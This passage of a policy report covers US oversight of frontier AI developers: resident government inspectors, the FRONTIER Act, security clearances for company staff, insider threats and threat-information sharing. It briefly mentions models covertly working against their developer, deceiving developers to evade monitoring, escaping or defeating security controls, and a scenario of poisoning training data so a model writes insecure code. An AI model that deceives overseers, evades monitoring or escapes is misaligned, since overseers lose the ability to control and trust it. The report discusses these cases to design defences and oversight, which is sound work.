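Congress could also require developers above a certain size to admit inspectors, without creating a licensing system. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally requires workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI companies could plausibly argue that they don't belong on that list. A careful statute would therefore provide for warrants or review by a judge, though both suit a single visit better than a permanent posting.

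The main bill before Congress relies on private inspectors. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own published safety rules. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether their safety practices were good enough. A developer could pay its yearly auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

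The bill would require inspectors, but not developers, to have a licence. That avoids the fight over licensing AI companies, but a yearly audit is much less than a permanent presence. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The Secretary would badly need information from inside the company to make that decision.

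Leicht suggests a cruder method, in which the White House tells companies to let evaluators in. He thinks companies would comply to stay on good terms with the administration, though he finds this dynamic objectionable and would prefer a law. The White House could start this within days, and a later administration could drop it just as quickly.

### What the person may see

Each kind of access would reveal something different:

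| Access | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | A jump in capability | They cover only what the company chose to test |
| Training plans | How capable the next model may be, months ahead | They are among the company's most valuable secrets |
| Incident logs | Escapes, break-ins and failed safeguards | Staff must record incidents promptly and honestly |
| Internal models | Abilities or behaviour that the company missed | The resident needs computing power and testing skills |
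| Meetings | Disputes about risk, and how leaders settle them | The real discussion may move elsewhere |

If a company will grant only one kind of access, incident logs are probably the best choice for detecting loss of control, especially if they include the raw alerts from monitoring systems. Logs are harder to tidy up than a presentation and less likely to contain trade secrets than a training plan. A resident official who also attends meetings can ask why an alert that looked serious is missing from a later summary.

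What embedded assessors can examine depends on the terms of their agreement with the company, as OpenAI's first embedded assessments show. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four private organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR may set its own priorities, but it may study only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns by trial and error), using only the access that OpenAI has agreed to.

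Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

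Apollo may not publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a refusal or redaction has affected its conclusions.

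These terms are reasonable for a public report, which might otherwise spread gossip or trade secrets. They would not suit a government resident, who should be able to pass on an unconfirmed warning in private and let officials check it. A resident's agreement should also follow the nuclear regulations by granting the same access as a regular employee has and forbidding anyone to announce a visit in advance.

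### Reports, deadlines and length of stay

A resident needs a home agency, and none of the candidates is ideal. CAISI has the most relevant technical experience in the civilian government, but little influence. It was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI release, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The NSA has more staff and can handle secrets, but many employees would hesitate to confide in an intelligence agency. The White House's Super Intelligence Force can get the president's attention quickly, but it might not pass on a warning that embarrassed the administration or a favoured company.

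CAISI still looks like the best place to send routine reports, since its staff are the most likely to understand them. A designer could make up for its weakness by letting residents also report emergencies to a named official with the power to act, and by automatically sending a copy to an inspector general or a congressional committee so that no one person could quietly bury a report.

Anthropic has proposed that companies report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, while the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. Fifteen days could be too slow for the scenario in Wasil and colleagues' paper, where the company might lose control within a few days of the first rapid gains. A resident could phone the home agency within hours and send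 a written report later. The company should be able to add its own account, but not to delay the call.

Residents also need to know what counts as urgent. The FRONTIER Act has a usable definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The definition covers unreleased models too.

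A four-month posting is enough for Apollo's narrow questions but barely enough to learn how a large company works. The nuclear limit of seven years looks too long for AI, because a resident's technical knowledge would go stale without time back at the home agency, and on-site staff can grow too close to their hosts. A posting of about two years, with a few months' overlap between successive residents, would be a sensible starting point. The two residents at a company should not leave at the same time.

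### What it would cost

As an illustration, suppose the government posts two residents to each of five companies and employs half as many again to cover leave, training and rotation. If each of these 15 people costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, travel and overheads, the programme costs $4.5 million a year.

The programme's 15 posts would cost very little compared with what the companies spend, but they would take up 45 per cent of CAISI's $10 million annual allocation. CAISI would have to cut much of its testing or get more money. ABC News puts the allocation at about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The same posts would take up less than 6 per cent of that.

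The example may also assume too few people. Apollo alone has six people at OpenAI to study a few questions. Placing six residents at each of the five companies, with the same allowance for rotation, would require 45 posts and cost $13.5 million, more than CAISI's entire allocation.

A budget of $300,000 per person probably would not attract the right people. Ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000, so after benefits and overheads, $300,000 covers roughly the highest salary the government can normally offer. Experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times as much, largely in shares. LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the government probably could not keep hundreds of AI security specialists at competitive salaries under its existing pay ceilings. Fifteen people is a much smaller target, but their pay would be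 subject to the same ceilings.

Federal hiring has problems besides money. LawAI found that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and conflict-of-interest rules can be a serious obstacle for people who hold company shares. One scheme lets agencies borrow outside staff and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, which have much of the expertise. What happened to Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, may also put others off. Burns moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director, but lost the job after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

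A resident needs to be able to read logs and code, follow a technical argument and keep asking awkward questions, but doesn't have to be a leading AI researcher, just as nuclear residents don't design reactors. A pair could combine an engineer with an experienced investigator from another industry, and they could ask specialists at CAISI or the national laboratories about anything they didn't understand. Residents like these are easier to hire at federal salaries, although they might miss subtle signs that a frontier researcher would catch.

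Charging the companies fees, as the NRC and the OCC do, could ease the budget problem and would let the number of residents grow with the industry. Congress would have to pass a new law to allow this. Higher fees alone would not lift the limits on federal pay, but Congress could change those too, as it did when it let the OCC set its own pay scales.

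## Clearing company staff

If a resident official learns that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of a developer's engineers, the official can ordinarily give the details only to an employee with a clearance. The American clearance system developed around defence contractors, which need classified information to do work the government is paying for. It works badly for frontier developers, because they mostly want classified information to protect themselves and because many of their researchers are not American citizens.

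### Finding a sponsor

People and companies cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, must sponsor the company and confirm that it needs access to classified information, usually for a particular contract. A developer that supplies models for classified military work could find a sponsor this way, but one that only wants warnings about hackers would find it much harder.

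The company then usually deals with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that clears contractors and carries out most government background investigations. The company signs a security agreement and appoints a facility security officer to run its security programme. That officer and the company's most senior manager both need personal clearances, so a chief executive who isn't a US citizen can hold up the whole application. Directors who don't need access to secrets can formally exclude themselves from it instead of being cleared. Some large companies avoid the problem with the chief executive by putting their secret work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers, but the staff who know the secrets may then work separately from the people who train the models.

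DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must declare whether foreigners own 5 per cent or more of any class of its shares, whether non-citizens sit on its board, and how much it borrows or earns abroad. This check matters for frontier developers because several have raised money from funds owned by Gulf states. A company with a foreign stake can still be cleared. If the investor is small, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, government-approved American citizens may have to run the cleared business.

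A company that wants to keep classified material on site also needs approved rooms and computers, though it may be able to rent them. The minutes of NISPPAC, a committee of officials and contractors that advises on these rules, describe services that let small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems (NISPPAC 2026).

### From questionnaire to decision

The company can now put employees forward for clearance, but only as many as the work requires. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, quotes the federal regulation that forbids contractors to build up a "cache of cleared employees".

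Each employee fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. It covers up to ten years of homes and jobs, along with foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. Lying on it is a crime. The government has begun to introduce a simpler form, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across federal agencies. When investigators reject a case for a problem such as missing fingerprints, fixing it takes 12.5 days on average.

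Investigators check criminal, financial and government records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and acquaintances such as neighbours and former colleagues. An adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs and misuse of computers. Few facts disqualify anyone automatically. For example, an engineer with parents in China would raise a concern about foreign influence, and the adjudicator would consider how close the engineer is to them and whether anyone could use the relationship to put pressure on the engineer. A rejected applicant can see the reasons and contest them.

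After a person is approved, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as they stay in the system. This continuous vetting has almost entirely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. An alert can cause trouble even if it turns out to mean nothing. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports complaints from contractors that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, with no deadline for settling it. Cleared employees must also report many foreign contacts, and report personal foreign travel before they leave.

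### How long it takes

The wait depends on who is applying and on how officials count:

| Group and period | Top Secret | Secret | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, April to June 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |
| Contractor staff, October to December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days | Fastest 90 per cent |
| Whole government, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | Fastest 90 per cent |
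| Government target | 75 days | 40 days | |

The latest contractor figures, which ClearanceJobs took from a DCSA presentation, are the best guide for an AI company. In them, a Top Secret clearance takes 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, which now takes longer than the investigation. The earlier figures, from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), left out the slowest tenth of cases, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase is real.

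Access to the most sensitive intelligence takes even longer. Much of it is "sensitive compartmented information", which agencies hold in separate compartments and release only after further approval. LawAI puts the wait for a Top Secret clearance with this access at six months or more, often about a year. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of 9 to 12 months for people joining its agencies, some of which also require a lie-detector test.

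All these numbers may be unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that more than 60 per cent of the clearance data they reviewed from fiscal year 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete. Agencies say they have since corrected how they calculate waiting times.

The process may also get faster. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported that DCSA was using AI for many small decisions and passing the results to a person. But much faster individual checks may not shorten the whole wait by much, especially when half of it is adjudication. The number of pending investigations rose again in spring 2026.

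Money is a smaller obstacle. According to LawAI, the government pays a little over $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance, even when the applicant works for a contractor. The company pays for the security officer and any secure rooms, and loses some of its employees' time.

### Routes without a contract

The Department of Homeland Security runs a clearance programme for people in private companies who help protect critical infrastructure. A federal official nominates someone whose job gives them a reason to see classified threat information, and that person goes through the usual vetting. The company needs neither a contract nor a facility clearance, because the employee hears or reads the classified information on government premises. These clearances are normally at Secret level, which rules out much of the best intelligence. AI isn't a critical infrastructure sector of its own, but an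 official could probably nominate a developer's security chief under the information technology sector.

An interim clearance lets someone see classified information while the investigation continues. LawAI's interviewees said it could save several months, although some agencies attach so many restrictions that it is little use. The regulation Jones quotes allows one only if the investigation has found nothing adverse, normally limits it to a year, and gives the holder no appeal if the government withdraws it. An interim Secret clearance doesn't cover nuclear weapons information, and an interim Top Secret clearance covers it only for people who already have a final Secret clearance. A company therefore could not use interim clearances to quickly assemble a nuclear testing team.

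The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people undergoing vetting can start work before the final decision. Officials sometimes cite this more favourable figure, but the work may not involve classified information, and only about half of agencies supplied data.

An agency with an urgent warning can give someone access to classified information for a single briefing. The person signs a nondisclosure agreement, hears the briefing and takes no documents away. In 2013 the FBI gave one-day clearances to security staff at scores of American banks and briefed them by video link at its field offices about the hackers attacking their websites. This would suit a developer facing an imminent theft. It works less well when the company has questions a week later, because the agency has to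 arrange access again.

A company with a facility clearance can also hire people who are already cleared. Within the Pentagon's system, accepting an existing clearance took about two days in spring 2026. Jones, who writes for a job board, recommends hiring cleared people to employers who can't wait, which makes sense for a developer that needs a cleared deputy security chief. But cleared experts in training large models are harder to find than former intelligence officers. Someone who has had no access to classified information for more than two years also generally needs a new clearance.

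### Whom to clear

The cheapest option is to clear a handful of executives and security chiefs. Five Top Secret clearances would cost the government roughly $25,000, and these people have the authority to act on a warning the same day. But a chief executive who hears about a flaw in a particular kind of server might not know whether the company uses it, and could not ask an uncleared engineer.

Clearing a team that tests dangerous capabilities would let the company judge whether a model's answers about weapons are dangerous, instead of relying on government scientists. But some of the company's scarcest staff would have to spend part of the week working in secure rooms. The results could also have to stay in those rooms, so testers who find that a model has correctly described part of a weapon may be unable to tell their colleagues which answer to train out of it. It may be better for cleared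 scientists at a national laboratory to do the classified part of the work and send back instructions that everyone at the company may read.

The most ambitious option is to clear everyone with access to model weights, in the hope of catching spies. For 500 people, the Top Secret investigations alone would cost more than $2.5 million. That is affordable, but most of these employees would never need access to government secrets, so no official could justify sponsoring them under current rules. Anyone who failed, or who wasn't eligible to apply, would need a different job. The company might also relax its other defences because everyone had passed, even though people with clearances can still take secrets, as Edward Snowden did when he copied the NSA's files while holding a Top Secret clearance.

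A developer should first seek clearances for its security chief, one executive who can order costly changes, and two or three engineers who know its computer systems well. At least two of them should attend any important briefing, so that they can question each other's interpretation and the company can still act when one of them is away. The developer can then seek clearances for testers if the government has classified information they would use. For people who handle model weights but don't need classified information, it should reduce the number with access and do its own vetting instead of seeking clearances.

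### Staff who are not citizens

American security clearances are for American citizens. LawAI observes that immigrants make up a large share of the country's top AI talent. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, identified by their papers at a major conference, and found that about 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since many immigrants have naturalised, and the proportions at any one frontier developer could be quite different.

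A non-citizen with rare skills can occasionally get a "limited access authorisation". It goes no higher than Secret, excludes intelligence, and covers only information that the government is willing to release to the person's home country, so it is practically useless for a Chinese researcher.

Suppose a security chief returns from a briefing and tells a team of ten to stop using a popular piece of software by the end of the day. Three members have clearances and know the reason. The engineer who understands the software best is from India and has no clearance. If told the reason, that engineer might point out that the company's version is already safe, or that another program has the same flaw. Instead, everyone without a clearance has to take the order on trust. If the briefing concerned spies from one country, colleagues from that country may suspect that the order is really about them.

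The longer-term effects could be worse. Managers may start to keep non-citizens out of meetings where secrets might come up, and then out of jobs that involve such meetings. American law generally forbids employers to favour citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, so a company that asked for clearances more widely than necessary could be sued. Companies should base research decisions on secret information as rarely as possible, and press the agency for a version of each warning that everyone may read.

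British vetting is somewhat more flexible. It has no blanket ban on foreign nationals, but applicants normally need about five years' residence in the country for Security Check clearance and ten for Developed Vetting, and some posts are reserved for British citizens. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British chief executive, so a plan that covered only Americans would leave out some of the people it most needed to reach.

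### Insider theft and the case for wider vetting

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking many more people. Ordinary commercial background checks cover little beyond criminal records and past jobs, so they would not reveal a gambling debt or a relationship with a foreign intelligence officer. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies. A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including designs for custom hardware, for the benefit of China.

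Vetting might have helped in the Google case, but probably not when the engineer was hired. Prosecutors said he took up roles with Chinese companies while still at Google, and that a colleague scanned his badge to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China. Monitoring his travel and outside jobs would have been more likely to expose him than a questionnaire about his past.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 has strengthened the demand for controls. The engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that companies need tighter limits on what employees can access. Such limits are more dependable than vetting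 because they also work against people with spotless backgrounds. They would do little to stop someone from hiding a microphone in a meeting room, which requires physical security.

Some proposals go further and aim for "Security Level 5", the top of RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants federal agencies to develop screening for AI staff who can reach sensitive systems, help companies restrict and monitor that access, and speed up clearances for key people in the industry. He also suggests a clear procedure for employees to tell the government about threats or suspicious approaches, which could start immediately and would need no clearances. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) would make protection compulsory in stages, with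 companies first reporting their security measures to the government, which would later set stricter standards. He wrote that no company had yet reached even the third level, the first that would probably stop insiders or criminal syndicates.

Government vetting includes questions about psychiatric treatment, debts and family abroad, which some good researchers will refuse to answer. Drug use is a particular problem around San Francisco. LawAI found that some agencies tolerate almost no past use while others overlook it after a few years, so an applicant can't easily predict the result. Marijuana use can still count against an applicant for a federal clearance, even though most states have legalised it in some form. Rules about foreign travel and contacts would also be a heavy burden for people who go to international conferences and have relatives overseas.

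Gekker and colleagues accept that overly strict rules can slow research, make a company less attractive to talented people, and leave it dependent on the few employees who have access. The experts they consulted ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not put them among the ten most important priorities. The group was small, with 14 people at the main workshop, but its rankings hardly support spending money on vetting first.

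### Vetting outside the classified system

Gekker and colleagues describe a tailored investigation that borrows parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, but grants no formal clearance. The company would sort its own information into levels, decide who needed access to each level, and repeat the checks when someone's access increased.

Nuclear power offers the closest precedent, as Nevo notes. Anyone who enters the sensitive parts of an American nuclear plant without an escort must first pass a background investigation and a psychological assessment. The plant's owner runs this programme under federal rules, and the FBI checks fingerprints. Most of these workers have no access to classified information. Non-citizens can also pass, which makes this approach much better suited to AI than the clearance system.

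AI companies lack the legal backing that nuclear plants have to vet staff. Federal law forbids most private employers to use lie detectors and restricts their medical questions, and a company has no right to ask an intelligence agency for information about a job applicant. Nevo therefore expects that Congress may have to make exceptions to employment law. Gekker and colleagues point to a provision in the 2026 defence bill as a possible starting point, though it concerned only companies that contract with the Pentagon for AI.

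The hardest part is deciding what the government should tell the company. If an agency reports only that an applicant is a "concern", the company will probably turn the person down, and the applicant may never find out why. Someone refused a security clearance can contest the decision. A law that allowed intelligence files to be used in company vetting should give applicants a similar right, with an independent reviewer who can see the secret evidence. It should also bar the company from using what it learns for other purposes, such as identifying employees who talk to journalists.

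### Clearing people before a crisis

The waiting time matters more in AI than in shipbuilding because the technology moves so fast. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, most of them in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. The average wait of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance is about 8 months:

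8 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 2.2 doublings

In November 2026 the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. If the trend held, that length would double 2.2 times before an expert who applied that month received a clearance, reaching about 125 hours, or three working weeks. Even during the 197-day wait for a Secret clearance, it would double 1.8 times, making the tasks about three and a half times as long.

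Task length does not measure danger, and the trend may slow, but a government that starts clearing people when a crisis begins will be too late under almost any assumption. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the company could lose control within days, so even meeting the official target of 75 days would not help much. In an emergency, officials would have to rely on people who already had clearances, on one-time read-ins, and on the president's rules for emergency disclosure.

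A National AI Reserve Corps would prepare some of those people in advance. LawAI describes a pool of experts from companies, universities and non-profit organisations who would get clearances when they joined, keep their normal jobs, and train with federal agencies perhaps twice a year. In a crisis they would become temporary government employees for up to 130 days a year. Rosen and Covino want an emergency council that could call on the corps to assess the threat and the government's plans for responding once an incident passed a set level of severity.

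The corps would avoid the rule against stockpiling cleared contractors, because its members would be cleared for a government job. It would need an agency to run it, and LawAI considers four candidates: the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI's parent body. Several researchers at frontier companies told LawAI they would be less willing to join a programme run by Homeland Security. Pay is another difficulty, although employers could make up some of the difference.

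Conflicts of interest could be the most awkward problem. If an OpenAI model escaped, the people who understood it best would be OpenAI employees, who would probably own shares. Federal ethics law generally bars government employees, even temporary ones, from official work that affects their own finances, unless they get a waiver. Employees of rival companies would have the opposite interest, and OpenAI would not want them reading its code. The corps would need enough members from universities and non-profits to handle an incident at any of the companies, and its lawyers should draft the waivers in advance. OpenAI's engineers could still answer the team's questions as company employees, but only those with clearances could hear the government's classified information.

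## Sharing threat information in both directions

An agency may legally warn a developer's security chief and engineers if they hold clearances, but the warning still has to reach them in a form they can use. Secrecy rules cause most of the difficulty here. When a company reports to the government, it worries instead about what regulators, courts or competitors might do with the information.

### A warning from an agency

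An American agency might intercept a message in which a foreign intelligence officer reports that an engineer at a frontier developer has agreed to copy the weights of an unreleased model from a backup server before the end of the month.

Analysts first have to recognise that the message matters, which requires knowing something about the company and what weights are. If the engineer is an American citizen or permanent resident, privacy rules normally require analysts to replace the engineer's name with a phrase such as "a US person". Other officials who need the name must ask for it and give a reason.

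The agency that produced the report then has to agree to share it more widely. Reports from sensitive sources are often marked "originator controlled", which forbids anyone to pass them on without that agency's consent. The agency may well refuse, because if only three people abroad knew about the engineer, the foreign service would soon work out how the Americans had learned of the plan. A 2015 intelligence directive requires agencies to warn people who face murder, serious injury or kidnapping, but it does not cover the theft of model weights.

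The FBI, which investigates spying inside the United States, would probably deliver the warning, but it might prefer to wait because investigators could learn more by watching the engineer than by alarming the company. Waiting is too risky with model weights, because a foreign government needs only one copy. The FBI and the company should agree in advance that the company may lock down its weights immediately and that any investigation will adapt to this.

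Analysts can share part of the report by writing a tear line. They restate the substance for people with a lower clearance or none, and leave out how the agency knows. A 2012 directive from the Director of National Intelligence tells agencies to do this so that their reports reach more of the people who need them. In the invented case, the company might receive any of these versions:

| Version | Contents | What the company could do |
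|---|---|---|
| Full Top Secret report | The engineer's name, the server, the deadline, and how the agency found out | Cut off one person and lock one server |
| Secret version for a read-in | Someone on the infrastructure team will try to copy weights from a backup this month | Lock the backups and check that team's activity |
| Unclassified tear line | A foreign service is recruiting insiders to steal weights from American AI companies | Review who can reach the weights |
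| Public alert | Foreign spies are interested in AI companies | Little that it wasn't already doing |

The company doesn't need to know how the agency found out, so analysts should cut that first and keep the place and the date if they can. They may have to cut the date too if it appeared in only one message, because repeating it would reveal that the Americans had read that message. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) also recommends lowering a report's classification on a timetable, which would let a company learn more once the details were out of date. That would help the company fix weaknesses but would come too late to stop the theft.

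Suppose analysis takes two days, getting consent five, writing the tear line three and arranging the briefing two. The warning arrives after 12 days, though the engineer may need only an afternoon to act on it. Agencies could reduce the eight days spent on consent and the tear line by approving standard wording for common threats in advance. Companies have wanted quicker sharing for years. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on cyber threats asked for faster warnings and unclassified intelligence, according to *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley.

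The security chief would probably hear the Secret version in a secure room at an FBI field office. The chief can then restrict the backups, require two people to approve any large transfer, and search the logs, but can't tell the infrastructure team why. Measures that apply to everyone are much easier to explain than suspending one person, and if the company dismissed the engineer, it might be unable to tell its own lawyers the real reason. Before leaving the room, the chief should ask which actions would expose the source and agree on a sentence to tell uncleared colleagues.

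Warnings about hackers are usually easier to share, because a company can block a malicious address without knowing who found it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine Chinese operatives using deceptive emails to steal passwords from several engineers at an AI company. The operatives study how the company filters its training data, then plant text in public code collections that will pass the filters. The next model writes subtly insecure code for American customers, and the company notices nine months after release. An agency that spotted the emails could have sent the company the emails' technical details within hours, without giving anyone there access to classified information. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the Department of Homeland Security set up an information-sharing centre where developers and security agencies would exchange such warnings.

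### A report from a company

In the other direction, the company has to decide whether it has found something worth reporting. A workable scheme could look like this:

| What the company finds | Trigger | First recipient | First message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worrying evaluation result | A model crosses a danger threshold agreed in advance | CAISI; the NSA for hacking; the Energy Department for nuclear weapons | The test, the result, and who can use the model |
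| A pattern of misuse | Signs of a foreign government, a weapons project or a planned attack | The FBI | What the users tried to do, with technical traces |
| A model acting against instructions | It evades monitoring, defeats a security control or enters outside systems | CAISI, and any outside victim | What it did, what it reached, and whether it is still running |

The first trigger depends on a clear threshold, which is hard to write. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), and many complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. One company might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. Vague rules can also lead companies to report everything to avoid blame, or to report too little because they fear that a report will fall outside the legal protections.

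Misuse reports raise a privacy problem. Hersman would let companies send suspicious patterns and high-risk prompts, but not logs that identify users. But an agency may be unable to match a pattern to a known terrorist without a name or account number. Federal privacy law may also restrict what a company can volunteer about its users' conversations, except in emergencies that threaten life. A sensible compromise is for the company to send the pattern first and preserve the account details until an agency gets a court order or an emergency justifies handing them over.

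No agency is the obvious recipient of the last kind of report. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that existing agencies were clearly responsible for biological and cyber threats, but that autonomous or deceptive models fit poorly into any agency's remit. CAISI is the best available choice, for the same reasons that it suits reports from resident inspectors. The reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is planning could receive the initial report and pass it on.

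The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, distinguishes continuous information sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after something has gone wrong. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties, and against deadlines that leave no time for analysis. An engineer who asks another company about odd model behaviour shouldn't trigger a legal reporting deadline by doing so. But a company could abuse the distinction by calling an escaped model a matter for informal discussion, so the reporting rule should depend on what the model did, whatever the company calls it.

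A report in two stages would meet the concern about deadlines. The company would give the bare facts within hours and its analysis later. Federal agencies already have to tell CISA about their own cyber incidents within one hour, and a 2022 law will give companies in critical infrastructure 72 hours to report theirs. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

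### What the law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA, is the main law governing what happens to a report after a company sends it. Under the Act, officials cannot release shared information about cyber threats in response to public-records requests, and regulators cannot use it against the company (CNAS, 2026). Sharing this information with other companies is exempt from antitrust law. Sharing also does not waive legal privilege (WilmerHale, *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire*, 2025). For cyber threats at least, the Act gives developers some of the protection that banks have when they talk to examiners.

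The Act also shields companies from lawsuits over information they share in good faith, and the protection is stronger when they use channels that the Department of Homeland Security has designated. Sharing is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no duty under the Act to act on it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. The government may use what it receives to prosecute certain crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

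The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not mention AI. An attempt to steal weights by hacking is clearly a cyber threat, and a customer's use of a model to write malicious software probably is too. A model that breaks out of a test environment might qualify, because it has defeated a security control. But the Act almost certainly does not cover a test result showing that a model can help design a biological virus, which has nothing to do with computer security. It also would not cover a model that deceives its developer without breaking into anything.

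Distillation is a borderline case because whoever does it may use ordinary accounts. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the current definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but that he would still like Congress to add distillation (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

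Developers who share threat information also risk violating export controls. Hersman warns that passing on controlled findings about weapons could lead to civil penalties or even prosecution, so silence is legally safer. The risk is lower when a report goes only to the US government than when it goes to another company, to Britain's AI Security Institute, or to a colleague who isn't American, because the rules can treat showing controlled information to a foreign citizen as an export. Classified nuclear information carries a greater legal risk. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a tester who gets a model to work out such information might commit a crime by receiving or mishandling it, and that confirming some other dangerous capabilities could itself be illegal. The 2015 Act doesn't protect against either risk, so Congress would need to write a narrow exemption for reports to a named agency.

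The Act's protections have lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended the Act to the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, refuses to support a long renewal without a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

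Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the Act does not protect what they newly share. It is unclear how much this matters. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That possibility matters for AI because many of the channels don't exist yet. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts who advised GAO on *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named uncertain liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

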